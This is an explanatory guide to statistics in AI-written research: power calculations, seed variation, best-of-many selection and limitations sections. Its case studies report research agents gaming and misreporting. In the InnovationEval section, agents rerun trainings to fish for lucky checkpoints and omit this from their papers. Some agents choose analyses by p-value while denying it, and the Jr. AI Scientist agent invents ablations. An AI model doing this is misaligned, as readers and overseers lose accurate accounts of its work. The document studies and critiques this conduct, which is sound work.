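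δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² = 15.7 σ²/δ², or roughly 16 σ²/δ²

In the three-seed example, the average variance of the two methods is 1.16. To detect a true gain of 1.2 points, the agent would need 16 × 1.16 / 1.44, or about 13 runs of each method. A gain of 0.6 points would take about 52, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

These answers depend on the estimate of σ, which is very rough with only six runs. Putting the two ends of a 95% confidence interval for σ into the formula gives a requirement of anywhere from about 5 runs to more than 100 for a 1.2-point gain. An agent can use a small pilot to see whether it needs ten runs or a thousand, but it shouldn't take "13" literally. It also shouldn't use the gain from the pilot as δ, because that gain may be due to luck. The smallest gain that would matter in practice is a safer choice.

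The formula also helps to judge fixed rules for the number of seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises at least 10 seeds per configuration, and at least 30 if the effect is small. With 10 runs of each method, a gain of about 1.3σ can be detected reliably, and with 30, a gain of about 0.7σ. For three runs, a common choice, the formula gives 2.3σ, but the true requirement is higher because the formula uses the large-sample multiplier of 1.96.

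### A false gain on 50 prompts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven language models as agents on 36 long research and engineering tasks. They published the notes that one agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote about its own work. The agent had to select up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to make a small language model better at following instructions. It could not change the training recipe.

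To save time, the agent checked each attempt on 50 prompts. In the second round, the trained model scored 0.52 and the original scored 0.48, a difference of two correct responses. The agent took this for a real improvement and tried to repeat or beat it for several more rounds, each with over 20 minutes of training. The notes give the number of wasted rounds as about eight in one place and six in another.

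The agent then switched to the full test of 541 prompts. The original model scored 0.4732, and the best trained model, which had a single update on 8 examples, only matched it. The agent concluded that the fixed recipe was too aggressive and was damaging abilities the model already had.

The notes give a standard error of about 0.07 for the short test and 0.021 for the full one. Both follow from the binomial formula, which applies when each item is simply right or wrong. If p is the share of correct responses and n is the number of items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n):

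| Test | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50) | 0.071 |
| 541 prompts | √(0.4732 × 0.5268 / 541) | 0.021 |

The supposed gain of 0.04 was smaller than the standard error of a single score on the short test. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.10. Because both models answered the same prompts, the actual standard error was probably somewhat lower, and the agent could have calculated it from the prompts on which the models disagreed.

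Neither standard error measures seed variation, because the formula uses only p and n, and both come from testing one trained model. If the agent had retrained on the same examples with a new seed and the score had moved by 5 points, the formula would still have given about 0.021 for each model. To measure seed variation, the agent would have had to train several models on the same examples with different seeds and compare their scores on the full test. Conversely, testing twenty seeds on the same 50 prompts would not show whether those prompts were typical.

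A paper that prints "0.473 ± 0.021" should state that the error covers variation from the choice of test prompts but not from training. If the agent had stopped after its second round, it could have written a paper reporting a 4-point improvement, and every number in it would have matched the run record.

The notes are a model's summary of its own run, and they also mention a caching bug that corrupted some early scores. But the standard errors don't depend on the rest of that account. The agent could have calculated them before the third round, using only the score and the number of prompts.

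### When the agent is the main source of variation

*Identical Runs, Different Results* isolates the variation that comes from the agent itself. In each run, an agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the final program on a million flights the agent never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. In their main study, they paired three agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings.

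The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing of agent and model was 0.0107. The averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, so results varied less with the choice of agent and model than from run to run. Both figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules. Including them raises the spread between runs to 0.0133.

Other sources of variation were tiny by comparison. The large test set kept the standard error of a single score to about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. Almost all the variation therefore came from the agents writing different programs, along with any changes in the online services that supplied the models. Each run had a seed number, but no code read it, so describing these as results "over 52 seeds" would mislead readers about what varied.

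Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the rule n = 16 σ²/δ² to the differences they observed:

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six pairings | 0.0095 | 20 |
| Larger and smaller model from one family | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two agents on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

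The table's agent comparisons use the widest gap on each model, but three runs of each pairing were still far too few to rank them reliably. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs for two pairings on the same model, the pairing with the lower overall average had the higher three-run average 28% to 44% of the time. A coin toss would pick the wrong pairing 50% of the time. The larger model's advantage across all runs was more than seven standard errors from zero, yet it lost 28% of comparisons based on one run of each model.

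The numbers in the table come from one task and are not general requirements. The gaps were also picked after the results were in, which makes them look easier to detect than gaps chosen beforehand. Large effects need far fewer runs. The agents improved on the starting program by an average of 0.0277, or 2.7 standard deviations, and every run that followed the rules beat it. A handful of runs could support the claim that agents improve this program, while a claim that one agent is better than another might take a hundred.

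Repeating runs on the same data would also not have shown how much the results depended on the year. The agents had checked their progress on flights from 2006, and the test flights came from the same year. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the same programs and tested them on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. The larger model's advantage also shrank, so detecting it would have taken about 82 runs of each model instead of 21. Even an accurate error bar over 52 runs on the 2006 flights can therefore be a poor guide to results on the next year's flights.

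Coding benchmarks with many tasks show a similar pattern. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite work by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran each of six agent configurations ten times on 500 software problems, at two settings for the randomness of the model's output. The standard deviation of the overall score exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36, a fourfold increase that matches the power rule.

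Li and colleagues found that models also differ in how consistent they are. They ran every model three times on each of 36 tasks and scored the results from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 over all its runs and 0.790 over its best run on each task, while Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.587 and 0.729. A single Kimi run is therefore a much less reliable guide to what the agent can do than a single Claude run, even when the published run isn't chosen for its score.

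### How often AI-written papers report variation

Counts of AI-written papers that report several seeds, error bars or significance tests are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who judged 49.6% of their 117 AI-written papers to be "underpowered". The rate was 25.6% for Claude Code, 41.0% for Codex and 82.1% for Kimi Code.

These percentages do not show how many papers used one seed, because that was only one of the reasons for labelling a paper underpowered. A paper with ten seeds and careful confidence intervals could still get the label if it used a single small dataset or a single model size, or described itself as a pilot study. The review form had separate questions about error bars, repeated runs and significance tests, but the reviewers combined their answers into one score for experimental rigour.

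Even a proper count of these papers would partly reflect the instructions given to the agents. The planning guidelines included an instruction to use "a fixed random seed", and the same one for the new method and all baselines. They also included a suggestion to simplify any plan that exceeded the time budget, with "fewer seeds" as the first example. The sample results file listed an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.002 alongside a single seed, 42. The sample table had entries such as "82.1 ± 0.3" with no explanation of the "±".

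The writing instructions, however, asked for the number of seeds and their values, and the reviewers had to check whether results came from several seeds. An agent could therefore lose marks for following the planning instructions. Fixing a seed helps others reproduce a number, but it doesn't show whether that number is typical. An agent can make its results reproducible and show how much they vary by fixing five seeds in advance and reporting all five scores.

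Some research agents decide which changes to keep before they have any measure of variation between runs. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) compares each change with the current best after one experiment, keeps it if the score improved, and reverts it otherwise. If that experiment is a single run, chance determines whether the agent keeps a change that makes no real difference. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) adds that loops built around a single score are known to raise it by changing seeds. A paper from such a loop might report one score per method because the agent never produced a second.

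Zhang and colleagues released all 117 papers with their code and logs, so other researchers could still tally how the papers report variation between runs. For each paper, they would need to record how many runs support the main comparison, what changed between those runs, how the paper defines its error bars, and whether the logs contain a score for every seed.

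## Reporting the best of many runs

Research agents usually try many versions of an experiment, and often report the one that scored highest. Error bars are calculated as if the run had not been picked for its score, so the reported error bar can be arithmetically correct but centred on a number that is too high.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose an agent trains the same classifier ten times, changing only the random seed. The method's true average accuracy is 80%, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run is equally likely to score above or below 80%, but the best of ten will almost always score above it, because the chance that all ten score below is only 1 in 1,024.

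If the scores follow a bell curve, we can calculate how far above the average the best one tends to be. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the average. The chance that all n runs do so is Φ(x)ⁿ, and the mean of that distribution is the expected best score:

| Number of equal runs | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
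| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The best of ten runs would therefore score about 81.5%, although no run used a better method than any other. With 10,000 test images, the binomial formula gives that score a 95% confidence interval from 80.7% to 82.3%, which excludes the true average of 80%. The formula accounts for the choice of test images but not for the nine runs that the agent left out.

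Extra seeds reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the agent tries ten useless changes to the method, runs each with five seeds and reports the change with the best average. An average of five runs has a standard error of 0.45 points, so the best of the ten averages is about 0.69 points too high instead of 1.54 points. But the error bar in the paper shrinks by the same factor, so the reported average is still 1.54 standard errors too high.

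Significance tests have the same weakness. If an agent tests 20 useless changes independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Tests that share data are not independent, which usually makes this chance somewhat lower. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but readers can apply the correction only if the paper gives the number of tests, including the ones the agent dropped.

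### Validation data, test data and disclosure

Choosing the best version is a normal part of machine learning. Researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a *validation set* for comparing versions and a test set for measuring the one they choose. An agent can fairly compare 50 learning rates on the validation set. The winner's validation score will be too high because picking the highest score partly rewards luck, but that luck does not carry over to the test set. If the agent instead reports the highest of 50 test scores, it has used the test set for validation and has no unused data left for measuring the result.

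Selecting the best run on validation data, as is correct, can still mislead readers when the runs differ only in their seeds. Suppose the agent trains ten models from one recipe, keeps the one with the best validation score and reports its test score. That score is a fair estimate for readers who plan to download that model, but those who plan to retrain it from the recipe should expect roughly the average test score of all ten.

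A paper that reports a selected result should disclose how many runs the agent made, how it chose among them, and which data it used to choose, and should also report a fresh evaluation. For example, an agent could write: "We trained ten configurations and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. We then retrained it with five new seeds. Its accuracy on the previously unused test set averaged 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points." The baseline should get as many attempts as the new method, because otherwise the new method will gain an advantage from the extra attempts alone.

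The AI Scientist's developers disclosed part of this for their workshop paper by reporting how many experiments and write-ups they had chosen from. Benchmarks can also state their rule for selecting scores. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the board game *Earthborne Rangers* and states that a model's headline score is the better of two scored playthroughs, after eight practice playthroughs. Readers can therefore work out that luck adds about 0.56 standard deviations to each score. The rule is the same for every model, but it favours erratic ones because their scores have a larger standard deviation.

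Averaging over many runs limits the influence of a lucky one. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, which compares AI models' attempts to speed up the training of a small image classifier, runs each solution 200 times and averages the results. The standard error of that average is about a fourteenth of the standard deviation across runs.

### An experiment with reversed test scores

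*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) investigates whether research agents use test scores to decide which results to report. It examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the version of The AI Scientist that searches a tree of experiments. In both systems, a language model judges the finished attempts and can see their test results. Agent Laboratory gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist compares all the attempts at once and picks the best.

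To prevent the models from relying on memorised results, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a classifier has to learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes. They collected 20 research projects for each system and took five candidates from each project, each with its own plan, code and scores. The five candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, so choosing by validation or test score led to the same winner.

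They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best. Each system judged each original and each reversed set ten times, which gave 200 choices per system in each condition:

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed |
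|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices in both conditions. The AI Scientist never picked the bottom candidate from the original sets, but it picked that candidate in almost half the trials once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the top candidate more often than any other.

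The reported p-values, below 10⁻³⁰ for The AI Scientist, exaggerate the precision of the result because they were calculated as if the 200 choices were independent, when they came from only 20 projects with ten repeats each. A rise from 0% to 49% is still very hard to explain by chance, but the size of Agent Laboratory's smaller shift is less certain.

A sensible judge might also have distrusted the reversed sets, since a model that does well on validation data and badly on test data seems to have failed to generalise. That could justify investigating the top candidate, but it is a poor reason to promote the one with the worst validation score. In either case the test score affected the choice, so the winner's test score is no longer an unbiased measure of its quality.

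The experiment does not show how much the selection inflates scores in these systems' papers. The inflation depends on how many candidates the systems compare and how much the scores vary by chance. With five equally good candidates, the best score is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, according to the table of expected best scores. Developers could avoid the problem by withholding the test results until the system has chosen a candidate.

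#### Metrics, datasets and faulty runs

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose favourable metrics. They gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They mislabelled some test examples to make one measure lower. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as the training loss. These choices were arbitrary and would confuse a reader, but they did not consistently make the results look better.

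The choice of datasets was more of a problem. Luo and colleagues sorted 20 datasets into five levels of difficulty and asked The AI Scientist to pick four, without telling it about the levels. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of the choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it did not. The system made these choices before running any experiments, so a paper could disclose every run and still make the method look better than it is.

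Choosing the highest score also favours faulty runs. In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a sound method could be expected to reach an accuracy of at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Luo and colleagues attribute the behaviour to internal feedback that favours quick solutions with high scores. Averaging over ten runs would reduce the effect of one such fault to a tenth of its size, whereas an agent that reports the maximum would report the faulty run's score.

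### InnovationEval

The two systems in that experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and their developers had built the selection step into the software. Newer agents have also selected lucky runs on their own initiative. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, presented in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), tests whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what the agents did when they ran out of good ideas.

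The two agents ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and a strong baseline to beat. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Both agents struggled to improve on the baseline, so they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. The agents then submitted the best result for each dataset, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary. The transcripts show that both had recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training).

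Reporting the best score on each dataset inflates the results more than reporting the single run with the best average. Suppose an agent makes ten equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, where the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best run's average would be about 0.77 points too high. If the agent instead takes the best score on each dataset, the average would be about 1.54 points too high, and the four scores may come from different models, in which case no single model achieved all of them.

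Readers had little chance of noticing the selection from the write-ups. Fable's mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both described their new mechanisms in detail, although Owen and Bye found that the mechanisms had little effect. Tracing scores to their source can catch a score attached to the wrong run, but it would not by itself have revealed the selection, because every score could have come from a real run.

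After Owen and Bye excluded the gains from rerunning, Fable's technique showed no improvement. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. That drop includes the correction for speed as well as the exclusions, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

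Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The reason matters less to a reader than the fact that the paper omits the number of runs. The evidence comes from two agents on one task, which is too little to estimate how often agents do this, but it shows that an agent can recognise the statistical problem in its working notes and still leave it out of the paper.

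### Rerunning the agent to correct a p-value

A reader cannot apply a Bonferroni correction if an agent does not disclose its search or describes it inaccurately. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) proposes a way to correct the p-value without knowing how the agent searched. The method relies on an agent's ability to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human researcher cannot do.

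Their examples come from the social sciences. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a minimum wage increase affected employment. The agent analyzes teenagers and adults separately, finds a larger effect among teenagers and reports that result. The p-value would be valid if the agent had decided on teenagers in advance, but it might have chosen differently if the results for teenagers had looked less impressive.

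The method answers this in four steps:

1. The agent completes its analysis and leaves behind the code that produced the p-value, p.
2. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the original data and runs that code on each one. Samples with a p-value of p or lower count as favourable, and the rest as unfavourable.
3. The researcher resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with a favourable sample, then repeats this for other samples of both kinds. Each time, the agent is free to choose any analysis.
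4. The researcher counts how often the agent chooses the original analysis again. Let a be the share of favourable samples on which it does so and b the share of unfavourable ones.

The corrected p-value is:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The weights p and 1 − p are how often favourable and unfavourable results would occur if there were no real effect. The formula therefore gives the chance of a result at least this favourable among the occasions on which the agent would have reported this analysis. For a reported p-value of 0.03, it works out as follows:

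| Same choice on favourable samples, a | Same choice on unfavourable samples, b | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.058 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.00 |

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, the p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis only when the result looks good, the corrected p-value is 1, because a reader would have seen a favourable result even if there were no effect.

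#### What the agents selected, and what they reported about it

Gunsilius and colleagues first gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Someone who ran independent tests and reported the best would need about 15 tests to find a false positive 54% of the time and about 41 to find one 88% of the time. After correction, the agents' rates fell to near the intended 5%. The prompt encouraged striking results, so a neutral one might produce fewer false positives.

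Behaviour on real data varied by model. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Across the experiments, some agents strongly favoured good results while denying it, so an agent's statement that it did not search for a good result is weak evidence, even if it appears in the paper.

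Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count. Suppose an agent looks at 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, keeps the five with the lowest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction for five. The threshold is then 0.01, and the chance that at least one of the 20 p-values falls below it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A reader who saw the correction would assume the chance was at most 5%.

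#### Assumptions and cost

The method requires a fixed prompt that the researcher wrote without looking at the data. If a person reads the first results and gives the agent new instructions, as Trehan and Chopra did in their project, rerunning the agent does not reproduce that person's decisions. The original code must also give a valid p-value for the analysis it performs, and the agent must not choose among several ways of calculating that p-value.

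The agent must also behave similarly on the smaller samples and the full data. The samples must be small relative to the original data, because otherwise they may share the features that led the agent to choose a particular analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues derive a limit on how much this can distort the estimated chance that the agent selects an analysis. For an analysis that the agent chooses half the time, the limit is 19 percentage points if each sample contains a tenth of the data, and 6 if it contains a hundredth. The original data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole households, which rules out ordinary time series.

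The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to recognise when two descriptions match. This assumption fails if the agent describes one analysis and runs another, and the coding agent that replaced a complicated planning method with a simpler one shows that this can happen. An agent can deny selecting without violating the assumption, because the method measures selection from the agent's choices.

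Rerunning the agent takes much longer than running its saved code on a small sample. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. Gunsilius and colleagues used a small pilot to decide how many favourable and unfavourable samples to use, which reduced the number of reruns needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five.

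For many machine learning papers, a fresh evaluation is more practical. A comparison based on five seeds has too few independent runs to split into smaller samples, and 40 complete reruns of a project the size of InnovationEval could take 120,000 hours of processor time. An economist usually cannot repeat a past change in the minimum wage, but a research agent can retrain its chosen method and the baseline with new seeds, test them on data it has not used and report every score.

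## Limitations and the strength of claims

An agent can report every run, label its error bars and still conclude more than its experiments support. A limitations section is meant to prevent this, but it does so only if each limitation states a specific weakness and the conclusion it affects, and the agent rewords that conclusion to reflect the weakness.

Suppose an agent trains a classifier to find tumours, using scans that all came from one brand of scanner. It could end the paper in either of these ways:

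- "Future work will explore larger and more diverse datasets."
- "All our scans came from one brand of scanner, and accuracy may be lower on others. We therefore claim only that the classifier finds tumours in scans from this brand."

The first sentence would fit almost any machine learning paper, and it doesn't change the main claim. A hospital with a different scanner can tell from the second that the result may not apply there. The agent has to make the same change in the abstract, because many readers read only that.

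An appendix to *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* lists each claim beside the evidence for it and the findings that would weaken or overturn it. The study pairs simulated worlds that follow famous laws with twins whose hidden law is different. The appendix has an entry for how much worse agents do when the evidence conflicts with what they already believe. That entry is marked "Not claimed" because the control runs in the famous worlds were incomplete, and it includes the comparison that would settle the question.

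### Confidence, scope and cause

A conclusion can be too confident or too broad, or it can name a cause that nobody tested. In the earlier three-seed example, a new method gained 1.2 points over its baseline, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 4.0. Suppose all those runs used CIFAR-10 and the method distorted the textures of the training images.

| Fault | What the agent writes | What is missing | Repair |
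|---|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence | "The method improves accuracy on CIFAR-10" | The interval includes a loss | Run more seeds, or call the result inconclusive |
| Too broad a scope | "The method improves image classifiers" | Every run used one dataset | Test other datasets, or name CIFAR-10 in the claim |
| An untested cause | "The method works because the network learns to rely on shape" | No experiment measured reliance on shape | Test images whose shape and texture conflict, or call the explanation a guess |

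Fixing one fault in a claim does not fix the others. By running 100 seeds, the agent could show that the gain on CIFAR-10 is real, but it would learn nothing about other datasets or about shape. Hedging does not narrow a claim's scope either. "The method may improve image classifiers" sounds more modest, but it still extends a result from one set of small photographs to every image classifier.

### Overread figures and experiments that never ran

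In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a research agent that starts from a published paper and its code, then modifies the method until it beats the original. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to write code and text. It wrote six papers on each of three published methods, and for each method a team member who knew it well picked the best paper. The team then checked the three chosen papers against the code and the results.

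Two of the papers reported findings that were not evident from their figures. Two also described auxiliary experiments that the agent had never run, despite instructions not to. These invented experiments appeared in sections such as the ablations and further analysis, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. Ablations are often a paper's only evidence about why its method works, so an invented one can lead readers to believe that an explanation was tested when it wasn't.

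Feedback from an AI reviewer made the problem worse. During development, when the reviewer commented that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score then rose. Miyai and colleagues found that telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. It also needed detailed, well-organised summaries of the real results, and even then some inventions remained. High review scores did not guarantee accuracy. For one of the three methods, the team chose a paper that had scored 6 over two that had scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims.

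The agent also wrote plausible but groundless explanations for its successes. In one task, its method had to distinguish images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard test code processes the two groups in separate batches, and a coding error made the method normalise each batch separately, so an image's score depended partly on which group it was in. This can raise the measured accuracy without making the method any better at recognising unfamiliar images. A paper that credited the gain to a better scoring rule would be wrong about the cause, even if it reported the measured accuracy correctly.

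The team submitted papers from an earlier version of the agent to Agents4Science, where AI reviewers found similar faults. One paper claimed "consistent improvements", although one of its two measures got worse on one dataset. Another reported that a technique helped Mamba, a newer type of language model, more than it helped a Transformer, and suggested that the difference in architecture was why. But the agent had applied the full technique to Mamba and a simplified version to the Transformer, which could equally explain the result.

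The prompts are partly responsible. Under them, the writing agent had to leave out limitations sections, and the feedback agent had to suggest more compelling wording "Instead of flagging claims as overstated". If the feedback called for an experiment that the writing agent could not run, it had to first try presenting the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice. The papers are therefore poor evidence of what the agent would have disclosed under neutral instructions. The invented experiments are harder to excuse, because the same prompts required truthful results and explicitly prohibited making them up.

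### Right answers with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026) argues in *Position* that research agents defend general claims that their own data contradict. The evidence comes from a physics simulation whose results anyone can recompute. In the simulation, a detector buried in ice records light from muons and electrons, and the agent must find a feature of the light's arrival times that distinguishes the two particles at distances of 10 to 25 metres. Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven of the 28 trials, by Eulig's count, the agent reached a result that held up but defended it with a wrong explanation.

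Four of the seven involve a general claim. All four concern how widely the arrival times spread within an event, measured in nanoseconds (ns):

| Agent | General claim | The agent's own runs | All runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Geometry spreads muon light over 10 to 15 ns | 6.7 ns at 10 m, against 6.5 for electrons | About equal at 10 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first case | Electron light spreads more at every distance | True at 10 m, reversed at 20 and 25 m | Muon light spreads more at 20 and 25 m |
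| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Muon light spreads more because of geometry | Reversed at 10 m | About equal at 10 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second case | Muon light spreads more, which makes spread a "robust indicator" | True at 10 and 20 m, reversed at 25 m | About equal at 10 m, and muon light spreads more at 25 m |

The first three claims fail on the agents' own data and on the combined data. The last case is weaker evidence for Eulig's argument, because the reversal at 25 metres was probably chance. Each run simulated only 50 events per particle, and the combined data show the order that the agent predicted at that distance. The combined data do contradict the agent's rule at 10 metres, where its own run happened to support it. The agent had noticed the reversal and attributed it to "increased photon scattering" without testing that explanation.

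The remaining three cases fit the argument less well, because the agents correctly limited their claims to short distances, but their explanation was wrong. They measured the share of each event's light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration. At 10 metres this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electron light starts more sharply. When Eulig instead counted the light in the first nanosecond, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

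The agents' measure reflected the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event contained about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a rare late photon that stretched its duration. If the last photon arrives after 200 ns instead of 40 ns, the first quarter of the event lasts 50 ns instead of 10 ns and includes nearly all the light.

None of the three agents had calculated the one-nanosecond figure. They had failed to test an explanation that their data could have refuted, but they were not defending it against evidence they had seen. The explanation can still mislead anyone who relies on it to extend the method to new conditions.

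Eulig's remedy is to use the explanation to predict the result under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, and then check that prediction. A machine learning agent could do the same. For example, if it claims that a new training method works because the method ignores mislabelled examples, the gain should grow as the agent deliberately mislabels more of the training data, and nearly vanish on clean data. If the gain stays the same throughout, the explanation is wrong, though the method may still be useful.

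Such a check needs more than one run. In the simulation, the usual order at 25 metres flipped in 5 of 26 single runs, so a one-run check would wrongly reject a correct prediction about a fifth of the time. Eulig's check and the one-nanosecond calculation together flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed both after identifying those cases, so they may do worse on new ones.

The study uses one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the trials, so it shows that agents make this mistake but not how often they make it. A larger study of laboratory reasoning found that agents made claims without supporting evidence in 53% of 619 tasks (described in Science News, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

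### Two papers full of caveats

Agents can also qualify their work heavily and still produce a poor paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent that had not seen the paper, then had one of the paper's authors grade the result. They call this a *shadow evaluation*.

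The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights along separate traits. The second required an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because new data differ from old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model calls and separate credits for experiments. On the conference's six-point scale, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

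Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence in the logs that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that the agents would report results selectively. The agents dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. In the personality project, for example, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

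Both graders also marked the limitations as adequately addressed. Viet Nguyen, who gave the alarm paper its 1, called its honesty "commendable" and wrote that it stated every limitation, sometimes to excess. Yet the paper concluded from a few failed signals that no useful ones existed, even though one of its stated limitations ruled out that conclusion. Nguyen objected to this, and the agent's own final review made the same objection: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

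Too many caveats can also make a paper's findings hard to see. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, found it so "heavily hedged" that it often obscured what the agent had done. In its own review, the agent criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

### When a caveat replaces an experiment

The agents had plenty of warning. Their own review step assessed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents ran some further experiments in response, but they met the most serious criticisms mainly by narrowing claims and adding caveats. Several of these criticisms called for a different design:

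| Weakness | What the agent could have done |
|---|---|
| Most tests of the alarm used artificial changes to the data | Test it on more of the public datasets in which the data really do change |
| The agent wrote its own version of a rival alarm | Run the rival's public code |
| The agent picked the personality traits by hand | Start from an established set, such as the "Big Five" traits |

The first weakness mattered a lot because the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent compared it with two rival alarms only on artificial changes, so the paper gave no evidence that it would beat them on real ones.

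The agents also had resources left. One spent just over a third of its budget for model calls and the other about 40%. The alarm agent abandoned all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

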